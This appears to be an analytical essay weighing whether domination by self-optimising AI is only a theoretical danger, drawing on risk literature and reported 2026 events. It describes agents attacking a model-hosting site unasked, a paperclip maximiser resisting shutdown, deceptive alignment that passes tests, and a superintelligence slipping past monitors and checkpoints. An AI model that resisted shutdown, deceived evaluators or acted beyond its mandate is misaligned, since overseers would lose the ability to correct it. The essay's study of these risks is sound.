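# Is the danger of self-optimising AI dominating society only theoretical?

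## Self-optimising systems and what it would mean for them to dominate society

Self-optimising AI is software that changes its own behaviour to raise some measure of success, and then learns from a world its earlier behaviour has altered. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces the worry that machines might come to run human affairs from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863, through the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, to present-day philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. People still disagree about whether the danger is more than theoretical.

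In September 2026 the disagreement became a national political issue in the United States. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10%, as Veiga (2026) reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*. Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One reason Amodei gave was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Amodei wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry. The other reason was an attack in July on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, by a swarm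 of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own). No one had asked the agents to attack it. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

On 14 September, President Donald Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax in a series of social media posts and likened it to warnings about climate change, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with Trump over the phone that there was too much alarmism. By November Trump had softened his tone, telling CBS that the risks were manageable and "I don't mind guardrails", so long as regulation did not leave the country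 well behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which drew on more than 100 independent experts, takes a position between alarm and dismissal. Veiga notes that it found early signs of some relevant abilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control, and that it described the likelihood and timing of that risk as "unusually ambiguous".

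### Six conditions

The two sides were not always arguing about the same event. Trump's posts, which RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes at some length, dismissed the idea of robots "marching into our Cities". Amodei was worried about a botnet, and Coxon about companies racing each other towards something none of them could control. It helps to break the fear into parts and look for each part separately:

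1. *Proxy.* A measurable score stands in for what people want, as clicks stand in for satisfaction, and the system counts as succeeding when the score is high.
2. *Adjustment.* The system changes its own rule of behaviour to raise the score. The rule is whatever settles what the system does in a given situation.
3. *Feedback.* The system's actions change the data, the people or the rivals behind its next adjustment.
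4. *Divergence.* The score rises while what people want falls.
5. *Resistance to correction.* The people affected, or the people in charge, cannot stop or correct the system in time, which is to say before it does harm they cannot undo.
6. *Self-improvement.* The system gets better at optimising without people doing the improving.

The list is a working tool for comparing very different cases, not an established definition from the literature. A *self-optimising system* is one that has a proxy, adjustment and feedback. It doesn't need to be intelligent or even involve a computer. A sales team that rewrites its pitch every quarter to raise its commission could qualify.

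Adjustment is easily confused with self-improvement. Software that changes a shop's prices every night is adjusting, but it would be improving itself if it worked out a better method of choosing prices and installed that method with no engineer involved.

A *feedback loop* is a chain of effects that comes back to where it started. Some loops steady a system. When predators eat too much of their prey, for example, they go hungry and their numbers fall. Other loops amplify the change that started them. Kasirzadeh gives the example of a government that increases surveillance, meets resistance from its citizens, and responds with more surveillance. Both kinds satisfy the condition, but fears of domination are mostly about the amplifying kind.

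Finally, a claim of divergence should name the people whose wants it concerns, because a rising score can benefit a company's shareholders and harm its customers. A harder problem is that a system that acts on people may change what they want, and someone whose tastes have shifted towards whatever the score rewards may be quite content. Whether the earlier or later wants should count is a question of values that better data will not settle.

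### A thermostat, natural selection and a shop

An ordinary thermostat is not a self-optimising system, because it never adjusts the rule it follows. It does have a proxy, since the reading at its wall sensor stands in for the comfort of the people in the room. It is also part of a stabilising feedback loop, because the heat it releases changes the next reading. But its factory-set rule, which turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above 20, stays the same after ten years of use.

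The thermostat can still fail if someone stands a lamp under the sensor, because the reading stays at 20 degrees while the room goes cold. A bad proxy is enough to cause this failure, without any optimisation. But the thermostat cannot drift, over thousands of small adjustments, towards whatever arrangement of lamps gives the best reading, and adjustment matters because it makes that drift possible.

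Natural selection involves a great deal of adjustment. Variants that leave more offspring become more common, and a change in one species alters the conditions for others, as when faster prey favour faster predators. But no one chose reproductive success as the score, and it does not stand in for anything people want, so it is not a proxy that can diverge from a purpose. A dog breeder who selects puppies on show points does use a proxy, because the points stand in for a good dog. When a flat-faced champion struggles to breathe, the points have clearly diverged from that purpose.

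The example also shows that a system can be very hard to correct without being clever. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, often faster than people can bring new drugs into use, without any plan or awareness of being opposed.

The shop's self-adjusting prices are the closest of the three to the systems in dispute, and some invented figures show how feedback affects them. Suppose the software resets prices each night to raise the day's profit, and an item costs the shop £6. At £10 the shop sells 40 a day, for a profit of £160. At £12 it sells 30, for a profit of £180, so the software keeps the price at £12. Over the next two months some regular customers notice and go elsewhere, and sales at £12 fall to 24 a day, for a profit of £144. The software tries £10 again, but the customers who left don't see the lower price, so the shop sells only 32 and makes £128. The software then returns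 the price to £12. Each change was the better choice given the data available, but the shop now makes £144 a day instead of the original £160, because the software's own prices helped to produce that data.

The shop's software is a self-optimising system because it has a proxy, adjustment and feedback. It also showed divergence in the first weeks, when profit rose while the owner was losing the regulars on whom the business depended. Then profit fell too, and the problem became visible in the accounts. The software shows no resistance to correction, since the owner can switch it off, and no self-improvement, since it will not find a better way of setting prices unless somebody writes one.

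### What domination would add

A system dominates a society when it steers much of daily life away from what people want and people cannot stop or change it in time. This combines two items on the list, divergence and resistance to correction, on a large scale.

Domination requires all of those elements. People use electricity at nearly every hour of the day, and a modern city could not do without it for long, but this dependence is not domination as long as people are getting what they want from it. A bank's faulty credit software might permanently ruin an applicant's finances and still affect only one part of life in one country. Scale is a matter of degree, and reasonable people will disagree about whether some intermediate cases affect "much of daily life".

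Self-improvement is one way people could lose the ability to correct a system, though it is not part of the definition. If the system gets better faster than its overseers learn how it works, they have less and less time to act. The definition doesn't require extinction either. A dominated society could be prosperous and orderly, even though its members could not change its direction.

### One takeover or many smaller losses

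Much of the public argument is about a sudden event. Kasirzadeh distinguishes between sudden and gradual existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of an irreversible decline in humanity's prospects. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, the risk is that AI causes such an outcome through abrupt, large-scale events. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions from AI build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

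Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is the standard illustration of the decisive kind of dominance. In this thought experiment, a superintelligent system has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. More computing power would help with almost any goal, so the system acquires some, which makes it better at acquiring more. It also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it couldn't make paperclips while off. As this process repeats, the system becomes more powerful and outsiders are less likely to be able to intervene. The danger comes from an extremely capable system pursuing a badly chosen proxy, and doesn't require malice.

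Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with an imagined 2040. Convincing fakes have spread through the news, criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of this is fatal by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack brings down power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, a public that no longer trusts what it reads cannot agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

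The decisive risk starts with one superintelligent system, which would affect everything at once, with change accelerating rapidly in one direction. The accumulative risk starts with many ordinary systems that each cause local disruption. Their effects spread along particular connections, such as from labour markets to politics, and build up gradually as each disruption leaves society less able to absorb the next. Kasirzadeh recommends central controls on advanced AI, similar to those on nuclear weapons, for the decisive risk. The recommendation for the accumulative risk is a network of sector-by-sector overseers who share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

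The 2040 scenario is a thought experiment, so it can show how the pieces might fit together but not how likely they are to do so. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity coming to an end, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic demonstrated. The pandemic is good evidence of how fast trouble can travel but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies and most of daily life recovered. Another objection is that no one could track so many small disruptions and predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is real and is a reason to build better monitoring, with thresholds and early warning signs. This seems fair as a research plan, but until someone specifies the thresholds, almost any bad news will appear to fit the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh accepts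 that the models still need to be built and checked against historical data.

The most important difference for the wider dispute is that the accumulative story does not depend on self-improvement. The decisive story needs a system that gains power quickly, and self-improvement is the usual explanation of how it would. In the accumulative story, feedback and divergence in many ordinary systems would be enough, provided that society's capacity to correct them wore down. This story need not end in a crash. Some writers fear a *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them. Even a very good argument that no machine will ever improve itself into a superintelligence therefore addresses only the decisive story.

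### Where the two sides part

The *sceptical view* is that domination by self-optimising AI is only a theoretical problem. The *continuity argument* against this view is that the feared dynamics already operate in markets, bureaucracies and recommender systems (software that chooses and orders what each user sees).

A sceptic can accept that many systems optimise for a proxy, adjust themselves, shape their own data and end up serving people badly, yet deny that they resist correction or improve themselves. The sceptic can point out that badly run firms go bankrupt, regulators impose fines, voters remove governments, and engineers make the improvements. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, take a broadly similar position. They expect AI to matter a great deal, and count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, but they object to treating AI as a separate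 species. They place loss of control among "speculative" risks, whose true size may be zero. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, add that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society, and that existing institutions provide stability, though they need serious reform. If that is right, people will usually have time to notice a problem and fix it.

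More examples of misleading scores will do little to persuade a sceptic who already accepts that a score can diverge from what it is meant to measure. A case in which people recognised that a system was harmful, tried to stop it and failed would be far more persuasive.

Those issuing warnings in 2026 disagree with the sceptics on these points, though for different reasons. Amodei argues that self-improvement, left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems they build. Coxon describes the more familiar problem of competition. In Coxon's account, people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but are locked in a race, because they believe that no one else will act responsibly if they hold back. Correction can fail this way without any machine resisting it, if the overseers conclude that stopping would hand the lead to a rival.

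Trump makes a similar argument against regulation. He told CBS that China has no such restrictions and that the United States should not fall behind by adopting them. Trump thinks the danger is manageable, but his argument would apply equally if it were not. A government that accepted it would find it hard to stop a harmful system, for reasons that have little to do with the technology.

Policy partly determines whether an AI system resists correction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. In his view, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing or legally required to hold it back when something looks wrong.

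## The case that the danger is only theoretical, and the replies

People who call the danger "only theoretical" can mean four different things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

Some people who call the danger theoretical mean that nobody has ever seen it happen. El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that no one has observed a machine redesigning itself ever faster, sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good described such machines.

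Others call the danger theoretical, meaning that the fear rests on a chain of untested assumptions. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out one such chain: by 2070, (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue plans of their own, (2) there are strong incentives to build them, (3) safe ones prove much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy, (4) some of the unsafe ones seek power over people, (5) the problem grows until humanity has lost all power, and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave each step a rough personal probability, which put the whole chain at about 5%. Long chains are very sensitive to such judgements. For illustration, if each of six steps had a 60% chance of holding, given the steps before it, the whole chain would have a chance of just under 5%, while at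 80% a step it would have a 26% chance. Two careful people can therefore accept the same argument and differ more than fivefold on the result.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk in a narrower sense: its true size may be zero, and research could tell us whether it is. (Misalignment here means that an AI acts against the intentions of its developer or user.) They explain the term by comparing two estimates. In early 2025 astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and the 2% reflected a gap in the astronomers' measurements that further observations closed. If an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, more observation is unlikely to settle the question, because the outcome depends on events that haven't happened yet.

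Finally, some sceptics hold that nobody could ever test the claim. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) write in *AI going rogue?* that no one can prove or disprove futures in which AI escapes control, and that scholars can only judge how plausible such futures are.

A sceptic cannot comfortably hold all of these views. If no observation could ever be evidence about the danger, sixty uneventful years are not evidence against it, and the research Narayanan and Kapoor hope for will not settle the question.

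### A speculative risk can still be a large one

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uncertainty about AI's risks is a reason to learn more, just as a 2% chance of an asteroid strike is a good reason to keep measuring. They want governments to make reducing that uncertainty a policy goal in its own right, by funding research on risks and monitoring how people use AI and how it fails. But they reject basing policy on someone's estimate of the probability multiplied by the size of the harm. Car insurers can calculate probabilities from past accidents, and poker players can work them out from the rules of the game. For AI there are no similar past events and no precise model, so the estimates are personal judgements, and they often differ by orders of magnitude.

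The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that also produced *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. The paper argues that the distinction between speculative and other risks does not hold up. Nuclear war was supposed to be the clear example of a risk that isn't speculative, yet forecasters disagree about it intensely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed by a factor of ten over the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Someone who knew the future would put either kind of risk at 0% or 100%, and everyone else has to argue about base rates. The paper also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust,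 for which no one has a precise model either.

Their second objection is that the distinction leads to bad decisions even if it is sound. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extended the curve of infections and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought very bad scenarios were unlikely, because most of the world usually does not change quickly. The base-raters' rule was reasonable, but it led them to the wrong forecast when an accurate one mattered.

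The objection about nuclear war seems right to me as a matter of degree, and the AI Futures Project concedes that the AI case is harder to estimate. The pandemic is a weaker comparison, since people had lived through pandemics before and nobody has lived through a machine takeover. Despite both objections, Narayanan and Kapoor's definition is useful because anyone who calls a risk speculative in their sense is claiming that research could settle it, and can fairly be asked which research.

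### The robot sent for paperclips

Narayanan and Kapoor answer Bostrom's paperclip maximiser with a smaller example, in which someone tells a robot to "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible". If the robot took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. The argument assumes that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well at minor ones, and that a system that would be dangerous with great power will already misbehave with very little. If both assumptions are true, the paperclip maximiser would never gain access to the world's resources. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of sceptical objections, includes an older, related argument that a machine clever enough to take over would also understand what people want.

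The AI Futures Project disputes the first premise by citing an episode from the summer of 2025. The social network X released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X briefly withdrew the chatbot and then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. This is good evidence that companies do not always test before release, but weaker evidence that they cannot correct a fault, since this one was obvious and X acted within the day.

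A better example comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay. The American software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which was not known when the prediction mattered. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals adopt such tools slowly. The case also shows that a system can pass its tests and fail at the real job without any deception.

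The second premise has a more serious problem. A system that understood its situation would know that stealing paperclips would get it shut down, so it would pay for them. Researchers call it *deceptive alignment* when a system behaves well while people are checking it and badly once it has enough power. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company uses the errand to test 1,000 designs, of which 900 are sound, 50 are clumsy and harmful, and 50 are harmful but able to hide it. The errand stops 45 of the clumsy designs but passes all the others, because the designs that can hide their harmfulness behave like sound ones during the test. Of the 955 designs that remain, the clumsy ones make up about 0.5%, down from 5%, while the concealed ones make up 5.2%, slightly more than the 5% they started at.

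Narayanan and Kapoor know this objection and accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard it as an important engineering problem. Developers can look inside the system they are testing, use other AI systems to help catch it deceiving them, and protect whatever it might attack, much as banks and power companies already protect themselves against human criminals. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is roughly as capable as people, but doubts that they will keep working once it is more capable. It compares the problem to espionage. A good password keeps out ordinary thieves, but an intelligence agency facing a rival state also has to worry about whether its own staff are loyal.

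Sceptics can also cite the Grok episode. People skipped the testing, so they can argue that the fault was human and the remedy is better management. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the argument from human frailty. According to this argument, AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with some human failing, such as carelessness, ignorance or malice. Reducing those failings therefore reduces the threat, and we have good reasons to reduce them anyway, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence.

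Swoboda and colleagues doubt both the opening claim of this argument and its conclusion. Several researchers might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when their results are combined. A defender could call this a human failing too, a lack of foresight, but then every harm from any technology would count as one, and the opening claim would be uninformative. The conclusion doesn't follow either, because people may have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. The errand robot argument has the same gap, since it works only if organisations test carefully and needs a further reason to think they will.

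Even if a dangerous system got through, people would still have several chances to stop it, according to what Swoboda and colleagues call the checkpoints argument. They could decline to build a superintelligence, keep control of the energy and chips it needs, avoid automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons of mass destruction, or turn it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker summed up the first option as "don't build one." In 2016 Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to destroy them and switch off the computers, though he has since become more worried, mostly about malicious use.

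Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would work once a superintelligence exists. They argue that such a system could persuade people to help it, make money on financial markets, break into weapons facilities without anyone granting it access, and store copies of itself in advance. These claims follow rather easily from their definition of a superintelligence, which already includes being far better than people at planning and persuasion. The argument will not persuade those who doubt that such a system can exist, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

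Their case against the earlier checkpoint, the decision to build, is more persuasive because it depends only on how people behave. To stop in time, people would have to recognise that the next system is the dangerous one, and then all agree not to build it. New abilities have often surprised even the developers. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, asked laboratories in 2023 to pause for six months, none did. (Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the institute.) Amodei's later call for a slowdown suggests that laboratories may not always refuse, but he was asking the whole industry, and the difficulty is getting every laboratory to agree.

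### Slow adoption and human control

Narayanan and Kapoor's reason to expect care is central to their position. They argue that AI's benefits and harms come mainly from its use, which can spread only as fast as people change their habits, workplaces and laws. For earlier technologies of this kind, that took decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign whole buildings around production lines. If AI spreads at a similar pace, people will see problems while they are still small.

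Narayanan and Kapoor support this with their study of about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also note that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They contrast AlphaZero, which could teach itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to improve through a similar loop of practice and correction because each mistake on a road can kill someone.

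They also expect people to stay in charge without approving every decision. Companies can audit a system before they release it, monitor it afterwards, limit its access to what its task requires, and install cut-offs that stop it automatically. They think badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that regulators can punish firms that use it anyway. The more reckless self-driving car firms did worse: Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. They acknowledge that social media went differently, because market forces were too weak and regulators too slow.

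The AI Futures Project replies that this evidence comes from the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can use ChatGPT without asking anyone. In one study, 76% of doctors had used it to help with clinical decisions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a single year, and in a survey of government employees, 51% used it daily or several times a week. The group thinks AI spreads like this because it can fit into almost any job as a human assistant does, without special installation or training.

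It also matters who the early users are. The AI Futures Project's story depends mainly on the AI laboratories, the government and the armed forces. The laboratories face little regulation, and nobody is more skilled at using the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor openly leave military AI out of their analysis, on the grounds that it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. This leaves a large gap in their argument that AI will spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

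The two sets of figures conflict less than they appear to, because one measures how many people use AI at all and the other measures how much of their work it does. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan is included in the 76% but still makes the decision. The relevant measure of domination is how many decisions people have handed over to AI and could not easily take back, and neither set of figures covers that. The figures are also from 2024 and 2025, which makes them old for this field.

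Programming is a more recent test. Narayanan, commenting online on a chart in which Anthropic tracked the automation of its own work, observes that many companies and teams now have AI write nearly all of their code. A year earlier, people had hoped or feared that this would cause an explosion of new software and make software engineers obsolete, but neither happened. Teams release software moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have benefited. This quite strongly supports the view that a task can be almost fully automated without a sudden change in the world around it. It gives weaker support to the view that adoption is slow, since programmers adopted AI quickly.

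The dispute over speed rests on another about ability. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that in most real work AI will not do much better than people who use AI, which would make keeping control a manageable problem. As tests of this view, they predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that luck plays a large part in both and that people are already close to the limit. The AI Futures Project sees no reason to put the limit there, because earlier apparent limits turned out to be only the best anyone had managed so far. Someone looking for the best possible forecaster in 1980 would have picked a professional pundit, but by 2010 would have picked one of the unusually accurate amateurs identified by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The group also points out that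 teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It argues that self-driving cars took two decades because today's machines learn inefficiently, and that machines may come to learn more efficiently.

### What no one had observed by November 2025

El Louadi makes a simpler argument. The feared catastrophe requires AI that keeps improving itself, is aware of its situation and plans strategically on its own, and has lethal aims that are impossible to correct. Sixty years of work and hundreds of billions of dollars have produced none of these properties, so people should become more sceptical. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), another paper from that autumn, likewise found no existing design in which autonomous self-improvement could be observed.

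El Louadi reports that experiments designed to produce self-improvement yielded modest gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off. Human researchers devised every major new design between 2023 and 2025, and no leading model had proposed and put into use a new kind of architecture. Performance had improved smoothly as developers added data and computing power. Spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi reads this as a sign of diminishing returns, whereas a self-improving technology would need less and less human effort.

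The exam scores don't show that AI progress is slowing. Once models get most of the answers right, they have few points left to gain, so yearly gains on the test must shrink however fast the models are advancing. The smooth curve doesn't rule out the danger either. The AI Futures Project expects growth to become very fast without a sudden jump, and compares it to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but steep.

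Events in 2026 undermined parts of the claim. El Louadi described models as lacking any strategic awareness. That became hard to maintain after the attack on Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI's agents, whether or not they were aware, together pursued an aim their developers had not given them. El Louadi also endorsed the view that people control every relevant part of the process by which AI improves. That is no longer a fair description now that AI writes most of the code in many companies and, by Amodei's account, recursive self-improvement is beginning.

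Other parts of the case still held in late 2026. No one had shown AI improving itself over many rounds with no people involved. Kapoor and colleagues gave leading AI agents open-ended research to do, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Narayanan notes that the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart remained at 0%. He also lists several stages that people tend to treat as one: handing a task to AI, automating the task, automating the whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement, and an intelligence explosion. Reaching one does not guarantee the next. No one had seen misalignment that was both lethal and impossible to correct, either.

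El Louadi anticipates the reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, and answers that so long an absence should still lower our estimate of the danger. That is correct in principle, but how far it should lower the estimate depends on whether we would have expected to see anything by now. For most of those sixty years computers could not hold a conversation, let alone conduct research, so even someone who fully believed Good's theory would have expected nothing to happen. The years since about 2023 are much more informative, but there are few of them. And if a failure were lethal and nobody could correct it, people could not prepare for it after seeing it happen.

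### A thin literature

If the danger were well founded, one might expect scholars to have explained in detail how it would come about. To check whether they had, Bareis and colleagues searched two large indexes of academic publications, Scopus and Web of Science, on 27 September 2024 for work linking AI with existential or catastrophic risk, human extinction, or "rogue" and uncontrollable AI. They found 233 items, of which 45 were duplicates. Reading the abstracts cut the remaining 188 to 110, and closer reading cut those to 81. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81 papers, using a shared list of questions about how its authors defined AI, how they estimated time and probability, and what they assumed about the surrounding society.

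Many of the papers defined AI by comparing it with people, and a considerable share described the dangerous kind as conscious, sentient or self-aware without explaining how a machine would become that way. Probability calculations were common. One paper suggested that chatbot-like systems could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%, and another proposed 5% as the most risk that people should accept. Bareis and colleagues think that such numbers make guesses look like measurements. Almost none of the papers discussed what an out-of-control AI would depend on, such as chips, data centres, investors and governments. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", a borrowed phrase for problems it would be nice to have, than to anything policymakers should prioritise.

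The complaint about missing conditions is the most useful one because it can be answered. An AI that needs a building full of scarce chips is easier to stop than one that needs only a laptop, so a paper that never mentions hardware leaves out part of the problem. The complaint about consciousness matters less. Grok did not have to be conscious to embarrass its owners, and *AI Risk Skepticism* points out that the argument for risk does not require a machine to feel anything.

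There are good reasons not to treat the 81 papers as the whole case. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their two indexes leave out some scientific views, and they cite an earlier review which found that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. Carlsmith's report and the AI Futures Project's essay both appeared outside academic journals, as did much of the work that people on that side consider their best. The search also predated most of the events people were arguing about in 2026. Its terms would tend to find papers about extinction, but could miss studies of how present-day models behave in tests, since those might never use the word.

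Swoboda and colleagues took up their project because critics of the existential-risk view had made their case mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, and rarely in rigorous academic work. The shortage of good papers on both sides suggests that the question is young, but it is a poor guide to which side is right.

### Whether the fear distracts from present harms

Another common objection is that talk of this danger draws attention away from present problems. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later, in a passage that *Big bang, low bar* quotes, the *Washington Post* described the danger as "a purely hypothetical risk". The researcher Timnit Gebru has called the talk of existential threat a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI. El Louadi, drawing on the writers Meredith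 Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, says such talk hides the growing concentration of wealth and computing power in a few companies.

This objection could be correct even if the danger is real, since a real danger can still distract people from other problems. It would show that the fear does harm, and researchers can study whether it does.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, the researchers divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation,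 a third read five about benefits, and the last read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later two experiments, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The alarming headlines did alarm people. They raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably lower concern about present harms:

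| Effect of existential-risk headlines on views of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause them (1 to 5) | up 0.18 (first) | up 0.12, not significant after correction |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | up 0.36 (second), not significant after correction | up 0.07, no clear effect |
| How much they would matter (1 to 10) | down 0.42 (second), borderline after correction | up 0.11, no clear effect |

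The correction accounts for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, since a study that tests many will find some effects by chance. The drop of 0.42 is the only real sign of distraction, but it just missed the usual significance threshold (an adjusted P-value of 0.051, against 0.05) and did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. Regardless of what they had read, people in that experiment thought AI was both more capable of causing present harms than existential ones and more likely to do so.

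These experiments are good evidence about individuals who read a few headlines, but they have little bearing on ministries, newspapers and research funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, likewise argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential programmes for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

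*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes how that could happen without anyone changing their mind. If funders and officials came to define "AI safety" as the prevention of future catastrophes, work on present harms would count as safety work only if it also reduced the risk of catastrophe. Funders would pass over projects on, say, biased hiring software, and officials would not think to consult the people who understood it. AI companies could talk about safety while resisting effective rules. This case is hypothetical but plausible, and a survey of newspaper readers would not detect it.

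Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the charge in what institutions have done. They break it into four supposed effects of existential-risk talk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for the future. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk. Public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown. They accept that there may be some trade-offs, because what helps with one kind of harm may be useless against another.

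The two sides also disagree about which risks now get more resources. Narayanan and Kapoor say that current safety research focuses heavily on harmful capabilities, and they would like more of it to study how people really use AI. The AI Futures Project calls this description false. It estimates that major AI conferences publish at least ten papers on problems such as bias and fairness for every one on catastrophic misalignment. It also estimates that Microsoft alone, with more than 400 people working on responsible AI, employed more researchers on such problems than all companies together employed on preventing AI catastrophes. The second comparison depends on a rough projection of about 125 catastrophe-prevention researchers worldwide. Even if the true number is two or three times higher, catastrophic risk doesn't appear to dominate the field.

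Narayanan and Kapoor have a better version of the worry, about remedies rather than attention. If AI might become an uncontrollable superintelligence, it seems wise to restrict it to a few closely watched companies. If AI is a normal technology, the same restriction would concentrate power, reduce competition and leave thousands of businesses exposed to a flaw in a single model. Each side's precaution could then make the other side's problem worse. The AI Futures Project replies that it does not want to ban freely available models while leaving the large companies alone, and that slowing those companies would reduce both dangers. The policies it favours may do so, but not every policy proposed out of fear of superintelligence would, so governments will have to check each one.

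### Where the leading sceptics stood in November 2026

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor briefly discussed recursive self-improvement. They said it might be possible, but thought AI would more likely take over its own development gradually. They also said that the speed of progress in the laboratory was not directly relevant to AI's effects on society. Because they rejected a sudden takeoff, they saw no need to imagine the world beyond the one they described. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they stressed that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable.

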